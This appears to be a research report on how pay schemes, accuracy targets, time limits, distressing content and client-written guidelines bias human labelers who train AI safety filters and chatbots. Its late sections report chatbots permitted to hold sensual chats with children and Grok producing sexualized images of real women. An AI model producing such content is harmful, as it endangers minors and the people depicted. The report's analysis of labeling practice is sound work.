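Suppose a labeler thinks a question about doses is harmful but expects only 40% of colleagues to mark it that way. If the labeler gets a 10-cent bonus for matching one randomly chosen colleague, an honest answer earns it 40% of the time and the opposite answer 60%, so honesty costs an average of 2 cents an item. Comparing the labeler with a majority increases the cost. If five colleagues each have an independent 40% chance of marking the item harmful, a majority will do so only 32% of the time, so an honest answer earns the bonus 32% of the time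 and a dishonest one 68%.

*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) shows that matching rewards honesty when each labeler believes that their own answer is also the most common one, as is usually the case with obvious items. It fails when a labeler notices something that others will miss, such as a slang term for a drug. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, calls these schemes disguised guessing games and gives the example of someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx in a photograph. Few others will know the species, so the winning answer is just "lynx".

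Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, explain how the problem can grow. In their model, harm is a matter of degree, and each labeler's impression of an item combines what everyone can see with some personal noise. The guideline sets a threshold above which labelers should mark items as harmful. If the threshold is high, a labeler whose impression falls just above it will expect a typical colleague's to fall below it, because an unusually strong impression is probably partly noise. The labeler therefore does better by answering "harmless". Once a few labelers do this, the threshold has in effect risen, and the same reasoning applies to items just above the new threshold, until everyone gives the same answer to everything.

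Violations are usually rare, which strengthens the pull. Suppose the guideline sets the line so that 10% of items are violations, and the shared and personal parts of an impression vary equally, as in the paper's main example. A labeler whose impression falls exactly on the line should expect only 23% of colleagues to mark the item as a violation. If everyone else answered honestly, a labeler who cared only about the bonus would mark only the most extreme 0.5% of items. Real labelers have consciences and don't do these calculations, so I expect a much slower drift, if any.

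 The drift would run toward under-blocking, though, and a manager watching the agreement figures would take it for an improvement.

Economists have designed more sophisticated scores, such as the Bayesian Truth Serum. It asks each person for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If labelers predicted that 30% would mark the dose question harmful and 40% did, "harmful" would earn the reward despite being the minority answer. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such schemes and concluded that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet, largely because participants can't understand how they work. In one experiment he describes, Gao and colleagues scored some online workers against each other and paid others a flat amount. The scored workers soon settled on untruthful answers that paid better,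 while the flat-paid workers were more truthful. Flat pay had an advantage in that game because honesty took no effort, but the result still suggests that an incentive can be worse than none.

### Scoring labelers against reference items

Reference items avoid the guessing game among colleagues by fixing the answer in advance. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyze them with a standard model from economics, in which an employer hires an agent whose effort the employer can't see. It runs in four steps:

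1. The developer announces a base wage, a bonus and a pass mark.
2. The labeler chooses how much effort to make, weighing the chance of the bonus against the cost of the effort. In one version, effort is the share of items the labeler reads properly, and they answer the rest by tossing a coin.
3. The developer estimates that effort from the labeler's answers to *n* reference items.
4. The labeler gets the bonus if the estimate passes.

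If labelers' effort were fixed, wrong verdicts would become exponentially rarer as reference items were added. But labelers who know that the test is reliable can ease off until they are only just above the pass mark. The developer's loss, compared with being able to see effort directly, then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of reference items. Going from 25 items to 100 would cut the loss by a little under 60%. With a bonus that rises steadily with the score, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so the same increase would cut it by 75%. But a sliding bonus doesn't guarantee any minimum level of effort.

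The paper also recommends that reference items have very certain answers and look like ordinary work. To test this, the researchers recruited 90 people on Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and asked each to choose the safer answer in each of nine pairs. One pair concerned someone who wanted to use social media to make an ex feel bad. Everyone earned £1, plus £0.50 if they got both reference items right. These items looked like the rest for half the participants, but included an instruction on which answer to choose for the other half.

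With disguised reference items, people who passed got 92.2% of the other seven pairs right, and people who failed got 81.1%. With obvious items, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Disguised items therefore seemed to separate careful from careless people slightly better, though with 45 people in each half the difference could easily be chance. Everyone could earn a bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus improved anyone's work. An AI reward model helped select all nine pairs, by picking ones where its confidence in the answer was high.

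The model's main limitation for studying conflicts of interest is its assumption that labelers may be lazy but never biased toward "block" or "allow", and that the developer always wants good labels. The advice to use items whose correct label is very certain makes sense for catching laziness, but these items will rarely expose a biased labeler.

### Accuracy targets at Facebook's contractors

Facebook's contracted moderators were scored on agreement and worked under the threat of dismissal. Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a vendor in Phoenix, for *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, published in The Verge. The moderators decided whether posts broke Facebook's rules. This work is close to safety labeling, but their decisions took effect directly.

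Facebook set an accuracy target of 95%. Each week it selected 50 or 60 of a moderator's roughly 1,500 decisions, and a Cognizant quality reviewer judged them again. Facebook staff then checked some of the reviewer's decisions. Cognizant's site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s. One moderator said that "accuracy is only judged by agreement," so if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the system counted the decision as correct.

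A sample of 55 is too small for a target that strict, since three errors put a moderator below 95%. Someone who agreed with the reviewer 95% of the time in the long run would make three or more errors in about half of all weeks. Even someone who agreed 97% of the time would miss the target nearly one week in four. By June 2019, the target at Cognizant's Tampa site was 98%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019), which would allow only one error in a sample of 55.

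The scoring also made it harder to earn the point by removing a post than by leaving it up, because moderators who removed a post also had to give the right reason. Suppose a moderator is 55% sure that a post breaks a rule and, if it does, 80% sure which rule. Removing it earns the point 44% of the time (0.55 × 0.8), while leaving it up earns the point 45% of the time. The moderator therefore does slightly better by leaving up a post that probably breaks the rules, an incentive that could have arisen without anyone at Facebook intending it.

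Moderators could appeal, which they called "getting the point back", and because their jobs were at risk, they had good reason to try every time. Cognizant later required them to get a more senior colleague's approval first. Some continued their arguments in the parking lot. One reviewer said that moderators had threatened to beat him up there, and he began bringing a gun to work. Moderators also told Newton that managers discouraged them from sending questions to Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying the client. When questions went unanswered, team leaders made their own rules, which moderators then had to follow.

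These accounts come from a small number of people at one company, and Facebook said they didn't reflect most contractors' experience. More recent reports suggest that pay still depends on targets. TBIJ's *My two years reporting on Big Tech’s hidden scandal* (2025) draws on interviews with around 100 moderators and other safety workers in 12 countries. Nearly all the moderators had pay that varied with performance targets, and bonuses could reach a quarter of their total salary. Many thought the targets were attainable, others thought them unsustainable, and several had lost their jobs for missing them. The article doesn't break the targets down by accuracy and speed.

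Foxglove (2025) alleges that Meta's moderators in Ghana earn a low base salary and depend on a performance bonus. Foxglove is a legal group that campaigns against Meta over these conditions, so its account deserves the same caution as a vendor's. Teleperformance, the contractor, told TBIJ (2025) that base pay there is more than double the minimum wage.

### When the client writes the answers

An accuracy score can rise while the labels get worse. Suppose a developer has 100 reference items about medicines, of which 90 are clear and 10 are doubtful. Independent pharmacists who read the guideline would block six of the doubtful items. The developer's product team, which is tired of complaints about refusals, sets the reference answers and blocks only two of those six. A labeler who agrees with the pharmacists on everything scores 96%. After losing the same four points a few times, the labeler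 learns to allow such questions and scores 100%, but now disagrees with the pharmacists on four of the ten doubtful items.

A careless labeler can even be paid more than a careful one who disagrees with the expert checker. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how often a labeler will match the expert. If a careful labeler would choose a particular answer 80% of the time and the expert would choose it 30% of the time, they will match on 38% of such items (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), while a labeler who tosses a coin will match on 50%.

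Dismissals add to the effect by changing who is left. If a vendor drops the lowest scorers each month, labelers who judge doubtful items as the client does are more likely to stay. Agreement among them rises, and majority votes start to favor the client even if no one has changed their mind.

### Making the score harder to bend

The most direct remedy is to have outsiders who don't know the launch plans write the reference answers, and to finalize those answers before labeling starts. The developer can still challenge an answer, but the record should show who asked for the change and why. Outsiders have biases too, and the psychiatrists whom Djordjevic and colleagues studied agreed poorly with one another even when they shared a rubric. A reference item should therefore affect pay only if several outsiders independently gave it the same answer.

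About half of these items should be harmless, and the score should show wrong "blocks" and wrong "allows" separately. A labeler with 95% accuracy whose errors are all wrong "blocks" needs different guidance from one with the same accuracy who makes both kinds of error.

A developer can also measure how careful labelers are without comparing their answers to anyone else's. *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes giving labelers some items twice and checking whether they answer the same way. The paper estimates that checking against an expert instead would take at least 100 to 500 items per labeler on three of the four datasets it examined. Someone who always clicks "block" would still be perfectly consistent, so the method works best alongside clear reference items, which would catch that person.

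Doubtful items are still worth including, as long as they don't affect pay. Frongillo and colleagues suggest collecting answers on a finer scale, such as low, medium and high, and converting them to yes or no afterwards. Combined with a scoring rule that discourages blind agreement, this gives the developer more control over the cutoff between yes and no. It also records how to treat the middle category as the developer's decision, much as NVIDIA's team did with "Needs Caution".

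Labelers who give a minority answer should be able to defend it without losing money. They could cite the part of the guideline they relied on, and a reviewer with no stake in the result could decide whether their reading is reasonable, even if the reviewer disagrees with the label. If the reading is reasonable, the labeler loses no points and the guideline's writers learn that their wording is unclear. Managers should also wait for a few hundred checked items before dismissing anyone for a low score, since a week's sample is too small to be reliable.

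A labeler who judges 200 items a day and is unsure about one in eight would need 25 minutes a day to spend one minute explaining each doubtful answer. The developer pays for that time if labelers are paid by the hour. Labelers paid per task would lose income by explaining, and most would soon stop.

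## Setting workload, time limits and exposure

Labelers on hourly pay can also lose money by thinking too long. Many vendors set an estimated time for each task, and some stop paying once the labeler exceeds it. Tight limits, long shifts and distressing material can change a label even if nobody has told the labeler what the client wants.

### When care costs money

Hourly pay becomes pay per task if a vendor pays only for the estimated time on each item. Suppose the rate is $15 an hour and the estimate is five minutes. A labeler who spends ten minutes checking a long conversation for hints of an overdose earns $7.50 an hour.

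The labeler might accept that once or twice. But doubtful items keep arriving, the labeler looks slower than everyone else, and the team lead asks why. Clicking at random is too risky because of the reference items. So the labeler learns to pick whichever answer is quickest to reach and hardest for a reviewer to fault.

A strict cutoff makes this worse. If an item expires after an hour and then pays nothing, a labeler who is still unsure after 55 minutes can either enter any answer and earn $15 or keep checking and risk earning nothing.

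AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) includes workers' accounts of both arrangements. It draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them. One worker checked YouTube videos that could last three hours, and said the vendor paid for five minutes even if the check took ten. A former worker on the platform Outlier described tasks that expired after an hour with no pay. Another worker recalled that the man in charge of rating projects for Google told staff, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job," because they had not yet secured the project.

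Of the 69% of respondents who had to meet estimated times, more than half felt the times were often too short to do the task accurately. A third escalated or skipped tasks every week for that reason. The report also states that 87% were regularly assigned tasks without adequate training, but that figure seems to include everyone except the 13% who answered "never". About 46% said it happened several times a week or more, and another 37% said it happened at least once a month.

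The two organizations that ran the study have a stake in its findings. AWU-CWA is a union for workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. They tested the survey on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. Their recruiting page, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, listed support for organizations that "build worker power" among its goals. People with grievances were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages may not hold for US labelers in general. The percentages also reflect workers' opinions of the time limits, and nobody checked the workers' labels for errors. The accounts of unpaid overruns are easier to verify, since an auditor can ask the vendor for its payment rules and timer settings.

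Unpaid waiting adds to the pressure to rush while work is available. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available.

### Which way a hurried labeler errs

Time pressure, like pay per task, favors whichever answer takes less work. That is often the default, the answer that stands if the labeler does nothing more.

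Tiredness could make restaurant inspectors more lenient and parole judges harsher, because their default decisions differ. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) point out that an inspector who cites a violation has to recall the rule, document the problem and perhaps argue with the owner, while passing an item takes almost no effort. They therefore expected tired inspectors to become more lenient. Parole judges preserve the status quo by refusing parole, and an earlier study of eight judges found that they refused more often as they made more rulings, and somewhat less often after a food break. Eight judges are too few to prove much, and their cases may not have come up in random order.

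Labelers seem to respond to this kind of effort too. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports that people in the *Bias in the Loop* experiment corrected fewer of the ready-made annotations when they had to supply the right value for each error they flagged.

Labelers on one team could therefore err in different directions depending on which queue they are working through:

| Queue | Answer that stands by default | Answer that takes extra work | Likely error under time pressure |
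|---|---|---|---|
| New requests | Allow | "Block", with a category and a reason | Under-blocking |
| Users' appeals against a block | The original block | Overturning it, with a reason | Over-blocking |
| Labels suggested by an AI model | The model's suggestion | A correction | Whichever way the model errs |

Payment rules can favor one answer even more directly. The same former Outlier worker described "adversarial probing", in which people try to make an AI system produce something it shouldn't. They had two hours per task and earned nothing if they didn't succeed. A tester with ten minutes left and a borderline answer would gain from recording it as a violation. If the developer then trained a safeguard on that record, the safeguard would learn to block too much.

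The layout of the screen can change people's labels even when no one gains from the answer. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) summarizes an experiment by Beck and colleagues in which people labeled tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. They marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first on its own screen, 41.3% when both questions were on one screen, and 39.3% when it came second. The gap of about seven percentage points between the highest and lowest figures came from a choice that a developer might leave to whoever builds the form. An auditor should ask who designed the form and whether that person had a stake in the result.

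### How judgments change during a shift

Ibanez and Toffel analyzed 12,017 food safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, one county in Illinois and one in New Jersey. They compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, so lasting differences in inspectors' strictness or kitchens' cleanliness did not affect the comparison.

Inspectors cited about 3.15% fewer violations with each additional inspection of the day. If that compounds, a restaurant visited fifth would receive about 12% fewer citations than if the inspector had gone there first. Inspectors also cited about 5% fewer violations when a visit might run past their usual finishing time, but this result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for each hour of the day. That loss of significance is hard to avoid because the risk of finishing late depends on the hour.

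Places with more violations at their previous inspection tended to be inspected slightly later in the day, so inspectors don't appear to have saved the cleaner places for later. Places where the visit risked running late had averaged 3.1 violations at their previous inspection, compared with 2.3 at other places.

Inspectors also cited 8% more violations at an establishment if the one they had just inspected had at least two more violations than at its previous inspection. A similar improvement had no detectable effect. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, the version published in 2020, estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if managers removed the effects of the daily schedule and doubled the effects of earlier findings.

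That estimate assumes that inspectors sometimes miss violations but never invent them, so more citations always mean more accurate inspections. Labelers can make both kinds of error. Someone who has just read a detailed suicide plan may see danger in the next ordinary question about paracetamol, so a manager who puts alarming items early in the queue to sharpen attention could cause more over-blocking.

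The daily decline probably applies to labelers better than its exact size does. Inspectors drive between sites, walk around kitchens and face angry owners, while labelers sit at a screen and make far more decisions, each much smaller. The closest evidence for labelers is a study of order effects by Beck and colleagues. They extended their hate speech experiment, which had many participants, by estimating how the chance of marking a statement as hateful or offensive changed with the number of statements a person had already judged. Both labels became significantly less likely as the task went on, though Beck describes the effect as small.

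Fatigue is one explanation. Participants may also have adjusted their standards after seeing worse examples, in which case a break would not help much. Either way, collecting more labels from people in the same state won't remove the bias.

The item a labeler has just seen can also affect how they judge the next one. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, examined three crowdsourced datasets and found clear signs of this. Having just used a label can make someone more or less likely to use it again. If every labeler sees the items in the same order, these effects fall on the same items for everyone and look like agreement.

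### Disturbing material

Some safety labelers spend their days reading about suicide, child abuse and torture. In 2023 TIME reported that Sama, a vendor, had paid workers in Kenya take-home wages as low as $1.32 an hour to review tens of thousands of toxic passages. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the passages included detailed descriptions of murder, rape and child sexual abuse, and the workers reviewed them to help train ChatGPT to detect and filter such text. This report counts that work as safety labeling.

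Psychologists have studied content moderators more than AI labelers. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company. The 80% response rate is a strength, because earlier surveys relied on anonymous online volunteers, who may have taken part because they were distressed. About 24% of these moderators had moderate to severe psychological distress, compared with 35% in the earlier research.

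Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point scale of distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less than monthly. Weekly or monthly exposure therefore seems to have been little worse than rarer exposure. Symptoms of secondary trauma, which come from exposure to other people's suffering, followed the same pattern.

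The survey took place only once, so it can't prove that daily exposure caused the distress. People who are already struggling may find more of what they see distressing. Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support reported that their wellbeing had improved.

Developers have a duty to prevent the harm to workers that these findings describe, whether or not it affects the labels. The survey did not measure how accurate moderators' decisions were, but distress could plausibly affect accuracy in several ways. Spence and DeMarco cite earlier research in which moderators reported becoming desensitized and detached, which might lead them to block too little. A frightened moderator might block anything that resembles the worst case they saw recently. Others might work as carefully as before but suffer at home.

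Distressing content can create a conflict of interest when workers' pay depends on labeling it. Most workers in the US survey said they could opt out of sensitive content or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their jobs if they didn't sign a consent form for such content. One worker feared that opting out would leave them with no tasks. These workers have a financial reason to keep labeling content that upsets them, and their distress gives them a reason to rush through each item.

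Measures that protect workers may also make accurate labeling harder. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) reviews a trial in which working moderators viewed unmodified images for two weeks and then either greyscale or blurred ones for another two. Positive mood rose among the 76 moderators in the greyscale group and fell among the 37 in the blurred group, who found the blur frustrating. Neither modification affected negative mood, though the trial was probably too small to detect a modest effect. Moderators elsewhere have complained that such tools make accurate work harder. A developer that introduces them should therefore measure wellbeing and error rates separately.

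### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that prolonged stress among labelers could affect a chatbot by leading them to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgment and unconditional validation, and that spend a long time on comfort before suggesting what to do. If someone writes that they have taken too much paracetamol, a strained labeler might favor several warm paragraphs over a short, kind reply that gives the number of a poison line straight away.

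Labelers might carry the strain into these comparisons from other work, such as moderating violent posts for the same vendor, or the comparisons themselves might cause it if they involve self-harm and abuse.

The paper starts with *p*, the share of labelers who would choose the warmer answer if none were strained. If a fraction *f* of labels come from strained labelers, and strain raises their chance of choosing that answer by *d*, the overall share becomes *p* + *f* × *d*. With *p* at 50%, *f* at 20% and *d* at 15 percentage points, the share rises to 53%. A reward model that fitted the new share exactly would widen the score gap between the two answers by about 0.12.

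Training can magnify that small gap. Developers usually apply a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its earlier version. With a penalty of strength λ, training multiplies the odds of the favored answer by e^(0.12/λ), so the odds would more than triple if λ were 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

The paper makes five predictions:

1. Labelers' preference for unconditionally validating answers grows with their total exposure to distressing content.
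2. The resulting style in chatbots is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
3. Chatbots trained by different groups of labelers under different conditions differ most on distressing prompts.
4. On those prompts, affected chatbots spend more of the answer on validation, relative to redirecting the user, than chatbots trained under standard conditions.
5. On borderline prompts, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected chatbots lean towards supportive conversation and away from formulaic refusals.

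Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge having no direct evidence that any of this has happened. Only their first prediction concerns labelers' own choices, and testing it requires companies' private records. The other four concern the style of finished chatbots, which could have another cause. For example, OpenAI's work with clinicians could also have made ChatGPT's answers more supportive and less formulaic.

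A developer could test the first prediction on its own labelers. It would randomly assign volunteers to queues with more or less distressing content, keeping exposure under a safe cap, and then give everyone the same comparisons to judge. Any difference between the groups' preferences would show the direction and size of the shift, and the hypothesis would be much less plausible if their preferences matched.

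### Choosing limits, queues and breaks

Developers should use a pilot to set time limits, but they should not base the limits on the average time per item. Suppose seven items in eight take 30 seconds and the eighth, a doubtful one that needs thought, takes four minutes. The average is 56 seconds, which is more than enough for the easy items but far too short for the doubtful one.

It is better to set a time limit by comparing labelers' answers in a pilot than by timing them, because people who realize that slow work will earn them a longer limit may slow down. The organizers can pay everyone by the hour and randomly assign them to limits of one, two or four minutes, or to no limit. They can then choose the shortest limit at which people's answers to doubtful items match those of the group with no limit.

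Reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points takes about 1,600 doubtful judgments per group. Twenty labelers who each see 25 doubtful items a day would produce that many in a little over three days. The pilot should run longer, since one person's judgments are not independent. The developer should repeat the pilot whenever the guideline changes substantially.

The time limit should be used only for planning. Labelers who exceed it should still get paid, and they should be able to save an unfinished item and return to it the next day. Unlike a food inspector, who would have to travel back to finish an inspection, a labeler who stops partway loses only a few minutes to rereading.

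To keep the extra work from favoring one answer, the developer can pick a tenth of items at random and ask for a written reason after the labeler answers, whatever the answer is. Labelers then can't avoid the writing by picking "allow". Requiring a reason for every answer would also be even-handed, but it would take much more time.

Ibanez and Toffel recommend limiting the number of inspections per day and visiting the riskiest places early, according to Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Tweaking Food Safety Inspectors’ Schedules May Boost Safety*. They also suggest leaving administrative work until the end of the day, according to The Counter. A labeling team can likewise put the most consequential items in the first hours and training or paperwork in the last. But if every suicide-related item comes in the morning, an auditor can't tell whether afternoon labels differ because of tiredness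 or because of the content. The team can avoid this problem by including a small random sample of each kind of item in every hour and giving each labeler a different order.

Repeated items can measure how careful labelers are, and they can also reveal drift if each labeler sees the same item early and late in a shift. People contradict themselves anyway, as *Consistency is Key* (2023) found in four language-labeling tasks, so the number of changed answers matters less than their direction. If 40 labels change and 28 of them go from "block" to "allow", a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

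Mixing harmless and disturbing items in one queue gives labelers some relief, but it may also expose everyone to something distressing every day. In Spence and DeMarco's survey of moderators, daily exposure was associated with the most distress. Whole days without such material may therefore protect people better than a small amount every day, though the survey didn't record how much the moderators saw each day. A developer could start with one or two days of sensitive work a week and monitor both wellbeing and errors.

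Labelers who reach a cap on exposure need equally paid work on other content, or they will lose income and may try to avoid the cap. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer interviewed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, suggests limiting roles that involve sensitive content to between six months and a year, then moving people to another role at the same pay. Only 1% of the workers surveyed said their employer set a time cap on sensitive work, so most vendors would have to introduce one for the first time.

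Breaks should also be paid and scheduled, because labelers with a quota will skip optional ones. For 50 labelers earning $15 an hour, two 15-minute breaks cost $375 a day, or less than four cents per label if each person judges 200 items a day. A manager trying to meet a launch date may still want to cancel breaks or shorten the time limits, so the developer should require approval from someone outside the product team and record each request.

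## How product goals reach labelers through the guidelines

A manager can also meet a launch date by changing the guideline instead of anyone's hours. Suppose a chatbot's health feature launches in three weeks and the labelers are marking too many health questions "block". The product team can try any of the changes below without asking labelers for a false label, and each would look like a routine update.

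| Change | What it does to "How much paracetamol is too much?" | What an honest labeler does |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the guideline | The rule covered any information useful for self-harm. It now covers only requests that state an intention to self-harm | Marks "allow", having marked "block" last week |
| Narrow the question | The form asked whether the exchange could lead to harm. It now asks whether the answer contains instructions for self-harm | Marks "no", even if the user sounds desperate |
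| Forbid skips | A labeler who knows nothing about medicines can no longer leave the question to a pharmacist | Guesses from the nearest worked example |
| Move the threshold | The filter blocked anything scoring 1% or more. It now blocks at 10% | Nothing different, as the labels stay the same |

A ban on skipping produces wrong labels, though the labelers who guess are doing their best. After any of the other changes, every label can be correct under the current guideline. Accuracy scores won't change either if whoever maintains the reference items updates the answers to match. An auditor who checks labels only against the current guideline will conclude that the operation is well run. To see what the change did, someone has to apply the old and new versions of the guideline to the same items.

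### Google's contracted raters

In September 2025 the Guardian reported on the contracted raters (Google's word for labelers) who score answers from the company's AI models. One vendor, GlobalLogic, assigns workers to support Google engineers on projects including the Gemini chatbot. Someone who works with GlobalLogic's raters estimated that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors (The Nation, 2025).

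According to the Guardian, raters who used to get 30 minutes for a task now got 15. A manager can therefore expect 32 tasks in an eight-hour day instead of 16. Raters of Bard, Gemini's predecessor, had made similar complaints to Bloomberg. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarizes interviews with workers at two other contractors, Appen and Accenture, where conditions had allegedly grown more frantic as the big companies competed.

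The Guardian also described meetings in which raters who had scored an answer differently had to reach agreement. In practice, the more forceful rater won. Suppose two raters are each right 80% of the time, independently, on a yes-or-no question. They will disagree on 32% of items. If forcefulness is unrelated to being right, they will settle half of those correctly, and the final labels will be right 80% of the time. The vendor will have paid for two raters and got the accuracy of one, while recorded agreement will have risen from 68% to 100%. Sending the disputed items to a third independent rater would have raised accuracy to about 90%. If the more forceful rater is also the one who talks to the client, the client's preference determines nearly a third of the labels.

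The clearest guideline change came in a document that raters received in April 2025, which allowed the model to repeat harmful content as long as the user had supplied it. Raters now have to decide whether the model introduced a slur, rather than just whether its answer contains one.

Google replied that its policy on hate speech had not changed and that ratings do not directly affect its models. Neither statement rules out a change in the labelers' working instructions, which a company can revise while keeping its public policy the same.

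The point about ratings depends on the word "directly". Android Authority reported that when critics objected to an earlier rule against skipping prompts, Google's spokesperson said much the same, but added that ratings in aggregate are "a helpful data point" for measuring how well its systems work. Google has long used search raters this way. When it tightened their guidelines to cover upsetting and offensive pages, Fortune (2017) noted that the ratings would not change search results directly but would help improve the underlying algorithms.

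A measurement can matter as much as training data when a launch depends on it. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 answers contain a slur or something similar, and in 30 of those the model is repeating the user. Under the old question, labelers mark all 40 as violations, a rate of 4%. Under the new one, they mark only the 10 in which the model isn't repeating the user, so the rate falls to 1% even though the model hasn't changed. Someone in the launch meeting who sees only the two percentages will think the model has become safer.

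None of this proves that a launch date prompted the April rule. There are decent reasons for such a rule, but the raters could not judge them.

### Labelers who guess what the client wants

Fieldwork at labeling vendors suggests that clients seldom need to pressure anyone. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two vendors, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, where people labeled images, including pictures of faces and damaged cars. They also conducted 24 interviews with labelers, managers and engineers who use such data.

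In Buenos Aires, a labeler with a doubt asked a reviewer, who asked the team leader, who asked a quality analyst, who asked the client. One reviewer recalled being entirely sure she understood some instructions until the client corrected the work. She concluded that "I had been wrong all along". She may have been, but she seems to have treated the client's correction as proof.

The same office once worked for a large company that wanted to know which vehicles drove into a gas station and asked the labelers to invent the categories themselves. The company had given the same test to several vendors and planned to hire the best. The quality analyst said the team tried to guess what the client would value most. People at the vendors told the researchers, in effect, that quality meant doing what the client expects.

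In Sofia, labelers sorted faces by sex, age and ethnicity, using a short list that the client had emailed. The labeler who managed the project thought nobody had asked him any questions about it. Miceli and her coauthors argue that labelers come to see the client's categories as natural, and so stop noticing that someone chose them. A more ordinary explanation is that many of the answers were obvious and the labelers were busy. The researchers also report that people found the work easier when the client's instructions were clear.

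A later study, Miceli and Posada's *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), comes closer to safety work because some of the tasks it covered involved marking hate speech. It drew on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews, mostly with workers on three platforms in Venezuela and at a vendor in Argentina. One worker said that a Latino would find a sentence like "kick the latinos out" hateful, but that the client would not and would mark his work wrong if he labeled it that way. Another client told workers not to label a type of image as racist, though the researchers considered it plainly antisemitic.

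The instructions often defined hate through categories that US law protects, which Miceli and Posada take as a sign that clients cared most about their legal risk. An engineer at a German company said that because "the client is the king", his company turns the business requirement into a labeling requirement. Some instructions warned workers that low-quality answers would get them banned without pay, and platform workers had no way to send objections to the client.

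The researchers found many of these workers through online groups and personal contacts, and finished the fieldwork in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Percentages from this sample would mean little, and the researchers sensibly don't give any. But the process they describe carries over to safety labeling. A company defines its labels to suit a business need and treats answers that fit the definitions as correct, and workers who need the money learn to give those answers.

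### Rules set above the labelers

A guideline can go badly wrong even with every approval in place, as Meta's rules for its chatbots did. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows* carries an August 2025 Reuters investigation of an internal document, more than 200 pages long, that defined what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. The document permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. It also let the chatbots write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and produce false content if they acknowledged it was untrue.

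Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. After Reuters asked about them, the company confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children, which a spokesman called erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. If a contractor had marked a conversation that those passages allowed as a violation a month earlier, the label would have been wrong under the document, even though it matched the policies the spokesman described.

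Court papers later partly showed who had wanted looser rules. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal documents that New Mexico's attorney general filed in a lawsuit against Meta. According to the filing, Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to chatbot companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. A summary of a February 2024 meeting, quoted in DZRH's copy of the story, recorded his view that Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and should let adults have racier conversations.

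Meta answered that the same documents show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reported that the company also accused the state of "cherry picking documents". The meeting summary gives the principles of choice and "non-censorship" as his reason and doesn't mention usage targets. The documents are better evidence that a chief executive can overrule safety staff than that growth was the motive.

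Owners' preferences can also change quickly, and for political reasons. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on what people could post about immigration and gender. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that people should be able to say on Meta's platforms what they can say on television or in Congress (Salon, 2025). New York Times reporters Isaac, Frenkel and Conger found that Zuckerberg had prepared the change with no more than a dozen close advisers after Donald Trump's election victory. The Intercept's *Facebook and Instagram Tighten Censorship Rules for Saying “Antifa”* (2026) revealed that in spring 2026 the company quietly tightened another rule, restricting some posts that contain the word "antifa" alongside what it calls "content-level threat signals". These rules cover users' posts rather than chatbots, but moderators have to apply them much as labelers apply their guidelines.

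The goal of growth is more obvious at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a 2026 Washington Post investigation, that Musk championed a metric called "user active seconds", which measures how long people spend talking to the company's chatbot, Grok. Hundreds of workers, whom xAI calls "AI tutors", label Grok's outputs. The company had told people on several teams to skip sexual material so that the chatbot would not learn to make it. But by summer 2025, one worker had heard that it was fine to label AI-generated nudes, and recruiters were to ask applicants whether they were comfortable with explicit content.

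Skipping had worked as a safeguard because unlabeled material can't easily become training data. After skipping ended, tutors could label every image accurately and still help teach Grok something the company had earlier chosen not to teach it. In January 2026, Grok produced many sexualized images of real women, and regulators in several countries opened investigations.

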